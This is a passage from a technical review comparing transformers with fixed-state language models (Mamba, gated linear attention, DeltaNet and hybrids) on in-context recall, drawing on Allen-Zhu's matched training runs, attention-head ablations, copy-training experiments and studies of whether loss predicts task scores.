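Allen-Zhu's study, the source of the opening example, is the most carefully matched comparison at this scale. Meta ran 64 training runs for it, 16 of transformers and 48 of fixed-state models, and each model had 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters. Every model trained on 1 trillion tokens of Nemotron-CC, a collection of web text that Nvidia filtered and partly rewrote with language models, except for four smaller transformers that trained on 2 trillion tokens. Each 8-billion-parameter run cost roughly $100,000. The results were public by December 2025, and the manuscript followed in 2026.

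The fixed-state architectures were Mamba-2, gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet. Their usual implementations differ in state size as well as update rule. At a width of 2,048, the default Gated DeltaNet has 1.5 times as much state per block as gated linear attention, and the default Mamba-2 has twice as much. (A block is a sequence mixer plus the feedforward network that normally follows it. The default Mamba-2 has no feedforward networks, so two of its layers count as one block.) Allen-Zhu gave all three the same state size and the same division of parameters between the recurrent layer and the feedforward network. For Mamba-2, this meant replacing every second recurrent layer with a feedforward network, so its results are for a modified version.

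Allen-Zhu also revised gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet. In the originals, up to a third of the recurrent layer's parameters go to an output gate, which rescales each channel of the layer's output. A gate with less than 1% as many parameters was enough, and the freed parameters were moved to other parts of the layer. The revised version of gated linear attention is called GLA5.

Half of the models also have Canon layers. A Canon layer takes the vector $h_t$ at each position and adds a weighted sum of the vectors at that position and the three before it:

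$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{i=0}^{3} w_i \odot h_{t-i}$$

The weights $w_0$ to $w_3$ are learned separately for each channel, and $\odot$ means multiplication channel by channel. A transformer with Canon layers has them at four points in every block: before attention, after the query/key/value projections, before the feedforward network, and inside it. Together they increase the parameter count by at most 0.15%. The fixed-state models already had a short convolution after their projections, so Allen-Zhu kept it and added Canon layers at the other three points.

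Canon layers make the comparison fairer, because an ordinary transformer has to use attention even to find out what the previous token was. They lowered the 8-billion-parameter transformer's perplexity on Wikipedia articles from 9.60 to 9.19 and GLA5's from 9.47 to 9.22. (The transformer with Canon layers, which Allen-Zhu calls LlamaCanon, also applies RoPE to only a quarter of each head's dimensions, so its improvement comes from both changes.)

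This produced a second pair of models with nearly equal perplexity, after the one in the opening example. The table compares the second pair with the plain transformer, all at 8 billion parameters.

| Measure | Plain transformer | LlamaCanon | GLA5 with Canon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, Wikipedia articles | 9.60 | 9.19 | 9.22 |
| Perplexity, last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 4.60 | 4.20 | 4.23 |
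| Average of 13 standard tests | 66.9 | 67.7 | 68.0 |
| MMLU | 60.6 | 62.4 | 63.0 |
| Questions about a supplied text (JRT) | 64.7 | 64.8 | 61.7 |
| Facts scattered through unrelated text (BabiLong) | 51.3 | 55.3 | 42.2 |

LlamaCanon and GLA5 differ in loss by about 0.003 nats per word on Wikipedia articles. GLA5 is slightly ahead on the standard tests, which mostly measure knowledge and common sense, but it is 3 points behind on JRT and 13 points behind on BabiLong, which both require using information from the prompt.

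BabiLong scores are noisy, and adding Canon layers to GLA5 lowered its score from 44.8 to 42.2, although almost everything else improved. But the highest score of any 8-billion-parameter fixed-state model was also 44.8, more than 10 points below LlamaCanon's.

The plain transformer does better than GLA5 with Canon on JRT and BabiLong, even though it predicts Wikipedia articles worse, by about 0.04 nats per word, and scores lower on the standard tests. If average loss determined performance on JRT and BabiLong, the transformer should have done worse on them.

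Canon layers also narrowed the differences among the fixed-state models. Without them, the Gated DeltaNet variant beat GLA5 by up to 1.1 points on the standard tests, but with them the two scored within 0.3 points of each other at every size and had almost the same training loss. Allen-Zhu suspects that much of the delta rule's benefit comes from access to the last few tokens, which a Canon layer provides more directly. The two models with Canon layers were also close on JRT at 8 billion parameters, where the Gated DeltaNet variant scored 62.1 and GLA5 scored 61.7, so the more elaborate update rule did little for recall there.

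### Birth years among unrelated text

JRT and BabiLong test reading comprehension or reasoning as well as recall, so Allen-Zhu designed a simpler test with five sentences of the form "[Name] was born in the year of [Year]." The names are random, the years are all different, and the sentences are spread through a chosen amount of unrelated Wikipedia text. The prompt ends by asking for the birth year of the first person named. A model that picks one of the five years at random is right 20% of the time.

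These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter models, with and without Canon layers.

| Background text | Two transformers | Six fixed-state models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% or more | 99.1% or more |
| 500 tokens | 99.5% or more | 94.9% to 98.2% |
| 2,000 tokens | above 97% | at most 68.2% |
| 4,000 tokens | 94.6% (LlamaCanon) | at most 50.2% |

All the models could answer when there was no background text, so they could process the question. With 1,000 prompts at each length, the sampling error is at most about 1.6 percentage points, far smaller than the gaps at 2,000 and 4,000 tokens. The same ranking held for every model size and all three lengths of background text, and even the weaker transformer beat the best fixed-state model.

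The size of the state can't be the reason, because five names and years take up a few hundred bits and the state in the 8-billion-parameter models can hold 537 million, as calculated earlier. But until the question arrives, nothing indicates that these five sentences matter more than the Wikipedia text around them. Allen-Zhu points out that accuracy alone can't show whether a model failed to store the year or failed to read it back.

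The question is always about the first person, so the answer comes before most of the background text and four competing years. This order is hard for a model whose memory fades, and a fixed-state model might do better if the question were about the last person. The scores therefore may not represent recall at every distance within the prompt.

The effect of model size depended on the length of the background text. At 500 tokens, the lowest score among fixed-state models was 72.5% at 1.3 billion parameters and 94.9% at 8 billion. At 2,000 tokens, the best fixed-state score at any size was 73.3%, from one of the smaller models. The smaller fixed-state models were trained on contexts of 12,288 or 16,384 tokens and the largest on 4,096, which may explain why the largest did no better. The transformers were trained on contexts of 4,096 tokens at every size, so longer training contexts don't explain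 their advantage.

At 500 tokens, even the transformers with 1.3 billion parameters scored at least 99.5%, more than any fixed-state model with 8 billion. The larger models had used about six times as much training compute and predicted text much better, with perplexities on Wikipedia articles between 9.20 and 9.47, compared with 13.67 for the plain 1.3-billion-parameter transformer. Attention's skill-specific gain on this test is therefore more than about six at that scale, although the scores are so close to 100% that this estimate depends on a difference of one or two percentage points.

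The plain transformers lost their advantage beyond their training length. At 5,000 tokens, they scored between 0% and 2.6%, worse than the best fixed-state models, while LlamaCanon still scored between 26.7% and 70.2%, depending on its size. The prompts with 4,000 tokens of background can also slightly exceed the training length once the sentences and the question are included, so the results at 500 and 2,000 tokens are clearer evidence about recall.

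### Tests that miss the gap

Developers often check long-context recall with a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a model must answer a question about one sentence hidden in a long text. In a common version, the sentence gives a "special magic number" for a keyword. All 24 of Allen-Zhu's model configurations trained on 1 trillion tokens scored between 99.4% and 100% on this test at 500 tokens. Some of the fixed-state models got a perfect score on the easiest version at 8,000 tokens, twice the length they had trained on.

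Allen-Zhu's explanation is that the needle looks out of place. A sentence about a magic number in the middle of an essay is so unusual that a model can easily learn to keep it, while a birth year blends in with Wikipedia text. The test is also easy because it has only one needle, so the model can answer with the only magic number it has seen, even if it hasn't connected the number to the keyword.

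Waleffe and colleagues' results suggest that this second reason matters a great deal. They used single-needle tests and multi-key tests, which add needles about other keywords. The table shows how the models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens scored on three versions of each test, at a length of about 4,000 tokens.

| Test | Transformer | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|
| One needle | 100%, 100%, 75% | 100%, 98%, 83% |
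| Competing needles | 99.5%, 94%, 58% | 40%, 14%, 6% |

The fixed-state models have trouble when they must keep several similar facts separate over a distance. Mamba-2 was about as good as the transformer with one needle but much worse with several. In the easiest multi-key version, the needles still look out of place in the surrounding text, but their odd wording was not enough for Mamba-2 to keep them apart. Competing facts alone don't cause the failure, since Allen-Zhu's models could answer questions about five birth years when the prompt contained nothing else.

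A test can also fail to show the gap because it is too hard. In Allen-Zhu's two-hop test, the model is given three people's birth years and told that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them. It must then give the birth year of someone in the second group, which requires finding the matching person in the first group and looking up that person's birth year. Guessing among the three years scores 33.3%.

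Even with no background text and a prompt of about 100 tokens, every model except the 8-billion-parameter transformers scored within 5 points of guessing. Those transformers reached about 50%, but most of that advantage disappeared with 500 tokens of background. The test can't rank the architectures because almost none of the models had learned the skill. The models might still be able to solve such questions if they could write down the intermediate step, but the prompt stops just before the year and leaves no room for it.

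### How far the results generalize

Allen-Zhu claims that fixed-state models learn to retrieve birth years more slowly than transformers under the same conditions, not that they can't learn to do so. Much longer training, perhaps on 10 trillion tokens, or a better mix of training data might let them do it reliably over 4,000 tokens. But Mamba-2 still failed the phone-book task after 3.5 trillion tokens of a different mixture that included 15% code, which is some evidence that more training isn't a quick remedy.

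More training data doesn't always improve the use of context in transformers, either. When Allen-Zhu doubled the data for the plain 1.3-billion-parameter transformer, its perplexity on Wikipedia articles improved from 13.67 to 13.30, but its JRT score fell from 56.6 to 56.4 and its BabiLong score from 36.0 to 34.1.

Allen-Zhu used a single random seed for all his runs because of the cost. The matched perplexities could shift slightly with another seed. The birth-year gap is unlikely to be due to the seed, since it appeared at three model sizes and in three kinds of fixed-state model, with and without Canon layers.

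Training on a single corpus is a more serious limitation. How often recall helps predict a text depends on the text's source, as the different rates of AR-hits in the Pile and FineWeb-Edu showed, and fixed-state models might learn to recall better from a corpus with more repetition. Allen-Zhu also tested the models only after pretraining, without tuning them on instructions or particular tasks. Other researchers can't easily check the effect of such tuning because the weights of the fixed-state models are not public, although the training recipes are.

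The runs also provide much more evidence about recall than about copying or in-context learning. Allen-Zhu did not test the copying of long passages, and the birth-year prompts contain no worked examples to learn from.

Other recent comparisons mostly agree about recall. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) compares smaller transformers and Gated DeltaNet models, with 29 to 834 million parameters, matched in width and depth. After additional training on contexts of 16,384 tokens, the transformers still predicted repeated rare word pairs well at long distances, while Gated DeltaNet got sharply worse. Gated DeltaNet also failed at long range on a retrieval task that a small state could in principle solve, which again suggests that the size of its state was not the problem.

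Earlier in the same series, Allen-Zhu trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and found that transformers beat fixed-state models at recalling birth years from 500 tokens or fewer. He now considers that result less convincing than the one from the larger runs. At the smaller scale, most differences between architectures on the standard tests were no larger than the variation between random seeds. Researchers still introduce new designs at that scale, including *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) and *Integral DeltaNet* (2026). Similar scores on standard tests in such studies may mean only that the experiment was too small to detect a difference.

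*MiniMax-01* (2025), a report on a commercial model, draws a stronger conclusion. In its scaling experiments, models with only linear attention did badly at retrieval, and it concludes that they are inherently unable to do it. Allen-Zhu's results don't support a claim that absolute, since his best 8-billion-parameter fixed-state model retrieved 98.2% of the birth years at 500 tokens. The hybrid model in the MiniMax experiments retrieved better than the model that used softmax attention in every layer.

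In *M²RNN* (2026), a model with only Gated DeltaNet layers averaged 42.2 on six tests of retrieval from real text and a hybrid averaged 51.4, though more than half of the difference came from a single test. All the hybrids in the study also beat the transformer, the best of them by 10 to 12 points. Attention evidently helps with retrieval, but these results give no reason to think every layer needs it.

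## Experiments that change a model's parts, training data or prompt

Comparing finished models does not explain why fixed-state models recall worse than transformers, but researchers can test possible causes by changing one thing and measuring again. If disabling part of a model ruins its recall but not its other abilities, the model was using that part for recall. If different training improves a model's recall while its state stays the same size, the size of the state was not limiting its recall.

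### Two heads that find the right letter

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, searched for the parts of a model that determine its score on MMLU. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer with 32 layers of 32 attention heads. Each prompt lists four options on separate lines (such as "B. Access Point") and ends with "Answer:". They found that the model chooses a letter in two steps, which they call gather-and-aggregate.

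At the line break that ends each option, a gather head in the seventeenth layer attends to the tokens on that line and stores a summary of the option and its letter in the vector there. At the end of the prompt, an aggregate head in the next layer compares its query with the four summaries, gives the most weight to the one that fits the question, and copies its content to the final position, where the model produces the letter. The model thus finds the letter by associative recall.

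To find these heads, Bick and colleagues removed layers from the end of the model one at a time. The MMLU score stayed about the same until they reached the eighteenth layer, then fell sharply. They kept the first 18 layers, removed all but one head from each of the last two, and tested the model without the remaining heads.

| Heads kept in the last two layers | MMLU | Six knowledge tests |
|---|---|---|
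| Gather and aggregate | 66.3% | 39.1% |
| Aggregate only | 24.4% | 39.2% |
| Gather only | 25.6% | 39.2% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 39.2% |

With either of the two heads removed, the model did no better than guessing on MMLU, but its scores on the other tests didn't change.

However well its heads worked, the pruned model couldn't have chosen the right letter on MMLU 66% of the time without some idea of which option was correct. Bick and colleagues also conclude that a model can do well on MMLU with limited knowledge, because the pruned model did so badly on the six knowledge tests, where guessing would average about 33%, but this doesn't quite follow. Those tests score the probability of a whole answer text, and the 14 missing layers may have been needed to express the model's knowledge as text.

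The experiment shows that MMLU requires a model to retrieve a letter from the prompt as well as know the answer. This explains why Waleffe and colleagues' fixed-state models could do badly on the lettered version despite having the knowledge.

The complete Llama model depends less on any single head. Bick and colleagues ranked its heads by how much each mattered for looking up values in an artificial dictionary, then disabled the top 20 of 1,024. The MMLU score fell from 68.1% to 38.1%, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 27.3% to 9.4%. The average on the knowledge tests fell only from 68.5% to 64.8%.

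A test's format also affects how much its scores depend on these heads. ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, has an ordinary version that scores answer texts and a conversational version. Disabling the same 20 heads lowered the score from 54.9% to 47.3% on the ordinary version and from 84.3% to 49.3% on the conversational version. A low score on a test of knowledge or reasoning can therefore come from poor retrieval.

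### Gathering and aggregating without attention

Fixed-state models use the same two steps, according to Bick and colleagues. They studied Falcon-Mamba, a 7-billion-parameter Mamba model, and Llamba, an 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model trained to imitate Llama. Calculating how much each earlier token contributes to a fixed-state layer's output gives something like a table of attention weights. Bick and colleagues blocked all contributions to the selected heads except those that gather-and-aggregate requires, and the pruned models kept their MMLU scores.

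(This disagrees with the finding of Arora, Rathi and colleagues that small Mamba models do the whole lookup in one layer. Bick and colleagues attribute the difference to the use of shallow models and artificial tasks in that study.)

The fixed-state heads were less precise. Their weights spread over neighboring tokens, as expected from a layer without the exponential in softmax attention. Llama needed one aggregate head to keep 98% of its MMLU score. Llamba needed two to keep 95%, and Falcon-Mamba needed four to keep 86%.

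Bick and colleagues then put attention into a fixed-state model. They trained 32 Mamba-2 layers separately, each to reproduce the output of the corresponding Llama layer, and assembled them without further training. The assembled model scored 64% on the knowledge tests, compared with Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, compared with 67%. When they replaced one layer at a time with Llama's original, most replacements made little difference or hurt performance, but restoring the eighteenth layer raised the MMLU score to 50%. Restoring only the aggregate head described above raised it to 44%, and adding a second head from the same layer brought it to 50%.

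Two attention heads recovered half of the drop in MMLU score. But the complete Llamba model, which has no attention layers, scores 60.7%. The replacement experiment therefore shows which parts Mamba-2 layers imitate badly when trained one at a time, but a fixed-state model might still learn to do the work of those parts when its layers are trained together.

Llamba did well on MMLU but not on harder retrieval. On SWDE, which tests extracting facts from web pages, Llamba scored 20.0% and Llama 90.8%. MMLU is an easy test of recall because its four short options appear just before the answer, so a fixed-state model can pass it and still fail on long documents.

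### How few attention layers a hybrid needs

Training a hybrid from scratch gives a cleaner comparison than transplanting heads, because all the layers can adapt to one another. Waleffe and colleagues trained a hybrid with 8.7 billion parameters on the same 3.5 trillion tokens and with the same settings as their transformer and Mamba-2 models. Of its 56 layers, 24 are Mamba-2 layers, 28 are feedforward networks and 4 are attention layers, compared with 32 attention layers in the transformer.

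They had chosen the proportion of attention layers by training models with 130 million parameters. Loss was lowest when about 8% of the layers were attention, and experiments with models of 840 million parameters confirmed this. The design they selected for its low loss also restored most of the missing recall.

| Test | Transformer | Mamba-2 | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 standard tasks | 53.2 | 54.7 | 55.8 |
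| MMLU, five examples | 50.1 | 48.7 | 53.6 |
| RULER, 13 long-context tasks at about 4,000 tokens | 77.6 | 52.1 | 82.0 |
| Labeling questions by type (TREC) | 68.0 | 54.0 | 68.5 |

The hybrid also looked up phone numbers perfectly in lists of up to 5,500 tokens, somewhat longer than its training contexts, whereas Mamba-2 became unreliable beyond 1,000 tokens. On the three tests with competing needles, the hybrid scored between 89.5% and 96%, compared with between 6% and 40% for Mamba-2. After further training on longer contexts, a version of the hybrid could look up numbers in phone books of more than 150,000 tokens.

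The hybrid has one eighth as many attention layers as the transformer, and each of these layers stores a quarter as many keys and values per token because its heads share them. Its cache is therefore 32 times smaller. A transformer could also share keys and values between heads, however. Waleffe and colleagues predicted that the hybrid would generate tokens nearly eight times as fast as the transformer with long contexts.

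The hybrid was not better at everything. Waleffe and colleagues extended both models to 16,384 tokens and tested them on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two documents. The transformer led 48.6 to 42.2 when the other documents in the prompt were random Wikipedia passages, but the hybrid led 44.0 to 37.3 when they came from HotpotQA itself. The researchers suspect that irrelevant documents confuse the Mamba-2 layers, perhaps because training joined unrelated texts into long inputs, but this would not explain why the kind of irrelevant document matters. They also noticed that small changes in wording affected the hybrid's scores more than the transformer's.

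The evidence on in-context learning is mixed. The four attention layers removed the 14-point deficit on TREC, but the transformer led on TREC by 78.5% to 74.0% after both models had been extended to 16,384 tokens. Five examples also raised the original transformer's MMLU score by 4.4 points and the original hybrid's by only 2.1. As with Mamba-2, the hybrid's higher score without examples may explain its smaller gain.

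Other hybrids also rely on their attention layers for retrieval. In Zamba2, a 7-billion-parameter hybrid with mostly Mamba-2 layers, Bick and colleagues stopped nine attention heads from passing information to the end of the prompt. The MMLU score fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while the average on the knowledge tests stayed at about 70%. They had picked those heads for their importance to MMLU, so a large drop is unsurprising. The result shows that this model learned to use its attention layers for retrieval, but the Mamba-2 layers might have learned more retrieval if the model had no attention layers.

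The large open models Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear (the source of the KDA layer) are hybrids of linear and softmax attention. MiniMax-01 was also a hybrid, but MiniMax later returned to full attention. These decisions are only weak evidence about recall, because developers also consider speed, available software and the input length customers need.

### Training a model to copy

In a hybrid, a few attention layers can learn to retrieve from ordinary text alone. Lindqvist and Orvieto tested whether a model without attention could learn to do the same with different training. They started with their 340-million-parameter DeltaNet model and the matching transformer. They gave each model a passage of ordinary text twice in a row and measured how often it predicted the next token correctly in the second copy, with teacher forcing.

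With passages of 2,048 tokens, the transformer was right 95.4% of the time and DeltaNet 56%. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet was right about 50% of the time, which is what it achieved without having seen the passage before. It was getting almost nothing from an exact copy of the text it had to predict. (The transformer fell to 33% at this length, because the passage and its copy together were twice as long as its training contexts.)

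Lindqvist and Orvieto then fine-tuned both models on copying passages of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. DeltaNet's accuracy at 4,096 tokens rose to 99.8%. After another round of training with passages of up to 16,384 tokens, it reached 98% at that length and 77% at 32,768. Its architecture and state size never changed, so a lack of memory can't have caused its earlier failure.

However, copy training reduced the model's accuracy at ordinary next-token prediction on unseen passages from 49.4% to 22.4%. So the experiment shows that the state can hold several thousand tokens of text, but not that it can do so while the model also uses it for the rest of language modeling.

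### Adding recall to ordinary training

Lindqvist and Orvieto therefore looked for gentler changes that would keep next-token prediction as the main task. They tried two, both in the last 20% of training, without adding tokens or training steps.

One change was to copy stretches of text, averaging 64 tokens, to a later point in the same context until about 10% of the tokens were copies. This raised the share of AR-hits from 1.7% to 2.9%.

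The other change was to give more weight to tokens that depend on distant context. At each step they ran the model on the full context and again on windows of at most 512 tokens. For each token they calculated

$$\Delta = \ln p_{\text{full}} - \ln p_{\text{short}}$$

where the two probabilities are those the model gives to the correct token with the full and the short context. If $\Delta$ was above 1, the token's loss counted $e^{\Delta}$ times as much as usual, up to a maximum of five. (They left the weight at 1 for any token with fewer than 128 tokens of short context, and rescaled the weights to keep their average at 1.) For example, if the longer context raises the probability of the correct token from 0.1 to 0.4, its loss counts four times as much.

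This method can only strengthen recall that has already begun to develop. If a model hasn't learned to use a distant cue at all, the two probabilities are the same and the token gets no extra weight.

The table shows results for the transformer and KDA. The document extraction score is the average of two tests that ask for particular facts from a document. The questions come from four reading tests. In the last column, the prompt ends with the four words that came just before the answer in the document, so the model has an exact cue.

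| Model and training | Document extraction | Questions about a text | Exact cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, standard | 52.1% | 29.3% | 68.3% |
| Transformer, both changes | 65.4% | 36.1% | 81.5% |
| KDA, standard | 21.0% | 30.2% | 43.6% |
| KDA, both changes | 39.1% | 35.1% | 66.1% |

With both changes, KDA nearly matched the standard transformer when given an exact cue, and its score on document extraction nearly doubled. When Lindqvist and Orvieto applied both changes from the start of training, the extraction score rose further, to 48.9%.

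The changes made general prediction slightly worse. KDA's loss on ordinary text rose by 0.054 nats, from 2.344 to 2.398, which is more than its original lead over the transformer. Sentence repetition alone raised the loss by only 0.012 nats and increased extraction accuracy from 21.0% to 31.1%. If KDA's loss falls with compute at the rate Kaplan and colleagues found for transformers, reversing the 0.054-nat increase would take about 1.6 times the training compute. Measured by compute-equivalent gain based on loss, the combined changes would therefore be a step backward, although they greatly improved recall.

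On AR-hits 512 or more tokens back, KDA's loss was 0.33 nats worse than the standard transformer's before the changes and 0.15 nats better after them. The other three fixed-state models also overtook the standard transformer on these tokens. But the same changes improved the transformer by 0.37 nats, which put it 0.22 nats ahead of KDA. The four fixed-state models' deficits relative to a transformer with the same training shrank by about 30% to 40%. Lindqvist and Orvieto's statement that the changes close the gap is therefore true only in comparison with a transformer trained without those changes.

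Better recall of single tokens didn't always produce correct answers. In one needle test at about 4,000 tokens, sentence repetition lowered Gated DeltaNet's score from 48% to 21% and gated linear attention's from 30% to 7%, although the models' teacher-forced accuracy on such tests improved on average. Giving AR-hits five times as much weight substantially reduced the loss on them but raised KDA's extraction score by less than 3 points.

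Longer exposure to repeated text seems to help more than heavier repetition. In smaller KDA models with 62 million parameters, repeating about 10% of the text during the last tenth of training raised accuracy with an exact cue by 8.0 points. Repeating the same share from the beginning raised it by 21.4 points. Both increased the loss by 0.029 nats. Each result comes from a single training run, but the difference is large.

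### Giving the model a better cue

Changing the prompt can affect recall without retraining. Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced the answer in each document with an unrelated word or phrase, so that the models could not rely on what they learned in training. They then prompted the models with either the original question or the four words that came before the answer in the document. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with supporting texts, the standard transformer gave the substituted answer 16.4% of the time with the question and 73.8% with the four words. KDA's scores were 14.4% and 60.3%.

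The two architectures looked almost equal with the original question because both usually failed to take the answer from the text. The exact cue made retrieval easier for both and revealed a gap of 13 points. A good cue can't help much, however, if the model has not kept the fact in a retrievable form. On a set of longer medical-device documents, the exact cue raised the transformer's score from 52.0% to 71.2% but KDA's only from 5.7% to 6.7%.

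### Reading the input twice

Most prompts put the document before the question, which is the harder order for a fixed-state model. *Just read twice* (Arora et al., 2024) proposes including both twice in the prompt, so that the question comes before the second copy of the document.

This reasoning comes from the problem of finding the elements two lists share. A model that reads the lists in order has to store the first one, so it needs less memory if the shorter list comes first. A question is usually much shorter than a document, so a model with a small state should do better when the question comes first. Repeating the whole input puts the question before the second copy of the document, without anyone having to identify which part is the question. According to Arora, it also works better than repeating only the question.

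Repetition raised the scores of fixed-state models by an average of 11.0 points on six tests of recall from documents. Arora's results also include transformers. These are the average scores for three models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens. (Based is the architecture that alternates short convolutions with linear attention.)

| Model | Input once | Input twice |
|---|---|---|
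| Transformer | 47.8 | 57.8 |
| Based | 40.3 | 51.8 |
| Mamba | 34.7 | 46.5 |

With two readings, Based did better than the transformer with one, and Mamba nearly matched it. But the transformer also gained 10 points from a second reading, so with two readings each, the gap between the transformer and Mamba shrank only from 13.1 to 11.3 points. Most of the benefit of repetition is therefore unrelated to limited memory. A transformer also processes each token without access to later ones, so its representation of the document can't reflect the question until the second reading.

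A larger Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens, averaged 42.8 with one reading and 52.6 with two. It used about 13 times as much training compute as the transformer in the table but scored lower in both conditions. The two models may have differed in other ways, so the comparison only roughly indicates how much attention improves the specific skills these tests measure.

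Repeating the prompt roughly doubles the work a fixed-state model does to read the input but leaves its state the same size. In a transformer, repetition doubles the cache and quadruples the attention work. Arora reports that Based with repeated prompts still processed inputs of 32,768 tokens 11.9 times as fast as a transformer using FlashAttention-2, an efficient implementation of attention. The advantage would be smaller with short inputs, and repetition isn't possible when text arrives continuously and the system can't store it for a second reading.

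The same group built the idea into an architecture that can use later parts of the prompt to select what to store from earlier parts, and then generates the answer one token at a time with a fixed-size state. At 1.3 billion parameters and 50 billion training tokens, the model reached 96% of the transformer's average score on the recall tests and scored 16% higher than Based. Better selection of what to store thus made up for most of the disadvantage of a fixed-size state, although the model's training objective also differed and included filling in missing words.

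### A limit of the architecture or a gap in training

The two main explanations for poor recall in fixed-state models are either that the architecture can't do better or that ordinary text doesn't teach the skill well enough.

State size must limit recall once there is enough to remember, but the language models discussed so far mostly fail well before that point. DeltaNet learned to copy 4,096 tokens with no increase in state size, so its original failure was due to training. Training is probably also why Allen-Zhu's models failed to recall birth years after 2,000 tokens, though nobody has retrained those models to check.

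Insufficient training also explains why the deficit on MMLU shrank with more data and why repeating sentences improved recall, but not why transformers learned to recall well from the same text. Waleffe and colleagues' hybrid needed only four attention layers, and no special training, to learn recall. When Lindqvist and Orvieto gave both architectures the same extra training in recall, the transformer stayed ahead.

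The explanation that fits most of these results is that fixed-state models can learn to recall much more than they usually do, but need more training on recall than transformers do. A fixed-state layer has to learn what to store before later text shows what will be needed, how to retain it, and how to separate it from similar entries. Softmax attention has less to learn, so ordinary text gives it enough of this training but gives fixed-state layers too little.

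This explanation is well supported for recall and for copying under teacher forcing. It is much less certain for in-context learning, where the main evidence from these interventions is the hybrid's improvement on TREC and its smaller gain from examples on MMLU. Bick and colleagues leave open whether the heads they found play any part in learning from examples. Lindqvist and Orvieto's models had only 340 million parameters, so how much recall training would help larger models is also unclear.

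## Whether equal loss predicts equal performance on tasks

Models with the same loss score about the same on many standard tests, although their recall can differ greatly. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) found similar scores at equal loss even when they compared Llama, a transformer, with Mamba. They conclude that developers can choose an architecture for its training efficiency without harming task performance.

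### One curve for Llama and Mamba

Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured two losses for each checkpoint (a copy of a model saved during training). One was the validation loss on ordinary text. The other was the task loss, which is the model's loss on the correct answer to a test question, given the question. They then fitted a curve, called a shifted power law, that relates the task loss $L_y$ to the validation loss $L_x$:

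$$L_y = K\,(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa} + E_y$$

$E_x$ and $E_y$ are the lowest losses the model could reach with unlimited parameters and data, and $K$ and $\kappa$ set the steepness and bend of the curve. If both losses fall as powers of training compute $C$, with $L_x - E_x = A\,C^{-a}$ and $L_y - E_y = B\,C^{-b}$, then eliminating $C$ gives a curve of this shape with $\kappa = b/a$ and $K = B/A^{\,b/a}$.

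Training a model for longer moves it along its curve of task performance against validation loss. To test a design choice, Mayilvahanan and colleagues changed it, retrained the model from scratch and checked where the new checkpoints fell. If the change only makes training more efficient, the model gets further along the same curve with the same compute. The checkpoints form a new curve if the change alters task performance at a given validation loss.

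Researchers trained Llama models with up to 417 million parameters and Mamba models with up to 420 million on three collections of text, and added public models with up to 20 billion parameters, for a total of more than 6,000 checkpoints. Changing the training text shifted the curve relating loss to task performance far more than any other change. The area between the old and new curves was 0.22 when the text changed, compared with 0.02 for architecture and 0.01 to 0.02 for tokenizer, model size, context length or optimizer settings.

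The table compares their largest Llama and Mamba models after about 8 billion training tokens. C4 is another collection of web pages, and the version of the Pile used here leaves out the copyrighted parts.

| Training text | Model | Loss on the same kind of text | Average loss on five kinds of text | Average loss on five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 3.58 | 4.04 |
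| The Pile | Mamba | 2.75 | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 2.75 | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.17 | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.17 | 3.58 | 4.78 |

The two architectures' average task losses differ by at most 0.16, in Mamba's favor. But the Mamba models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have almost the same average loss on text and differ by 0.87 in task loss. Equal loss on text therefore doesn't predict equal task performance for models trained on different text, even when the architecture is the same.

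The results for single tasks are less consistent. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the Mamba model trained on FineWeb-Edu had a loss of 5.27 and the Llama model 5.73. The architectures also differed on unfamiliar text. When trained on FineWeb-Edu or C4, Mamba had a loss on the Pile 0.08 to 0.17 nats higher than Llama's at both model sizes compared. When the two were trained on the Pile, their losses differed by no more than 0.01 nats. Weaker recall might contribute, because the Pile repeats many word pairs that would be rare in the other collections. Mamba may also adapt less well to unfamiliar text.

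### Abilities as a function of loss

Among transformers, the evidence that loss predicts task scores is even stronger. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese. They gave 12 tests to checkpoints saved about every 43 billion tokens. On each test, the scores of all three models followed the same curve when plotted against loss, so a small model trained for a long time did as well as a large model that reached the same loss sooner. A rank correlation of −1 between loss and score would mean that a lower loss always came with a higher score. The correlation was −0.996 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and −0.80 on MMLU.

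All three models scored at chance on MMLU, the GSM8K mathematics problems and a Chinese counterpart of each until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores rose. Du and colleagues propose to call an ability emergent if it is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. To check whether the threshold on MMLU came from scoring each answer as right or wrong, they used the probability of the correct choice instead, and the threshold remained.

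One of the tests, RACE, consists of questions about an article in the prompt, and scores on it had a rank correlation of −0.977 with loss. So loss can predict how well transformers use their context. This is expected because a transformer's recall, knowledge and grammar all improve during training as its loss falls. The correlation doesn't show that a fixed-state model with the same loss would have improved as much as a transformer in each.

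Du and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider non-transformer architectures. The loss threshold for MMLU may well depend on architecture, because Waleffe's Mamba model had trouble with the test's lettered answer format even though it had the necessary knowledge.

### Why these tasks miss a recall deficit

Mayilvahanan and colleagues used nine test sets:

- ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and MMLU, which contain school and exam questions
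- HellaSwag, COPA, PIQA, SocialIQA and CommonsenseQA, which test common sense about events, objects and people
- WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous word such as a pronoun refers to

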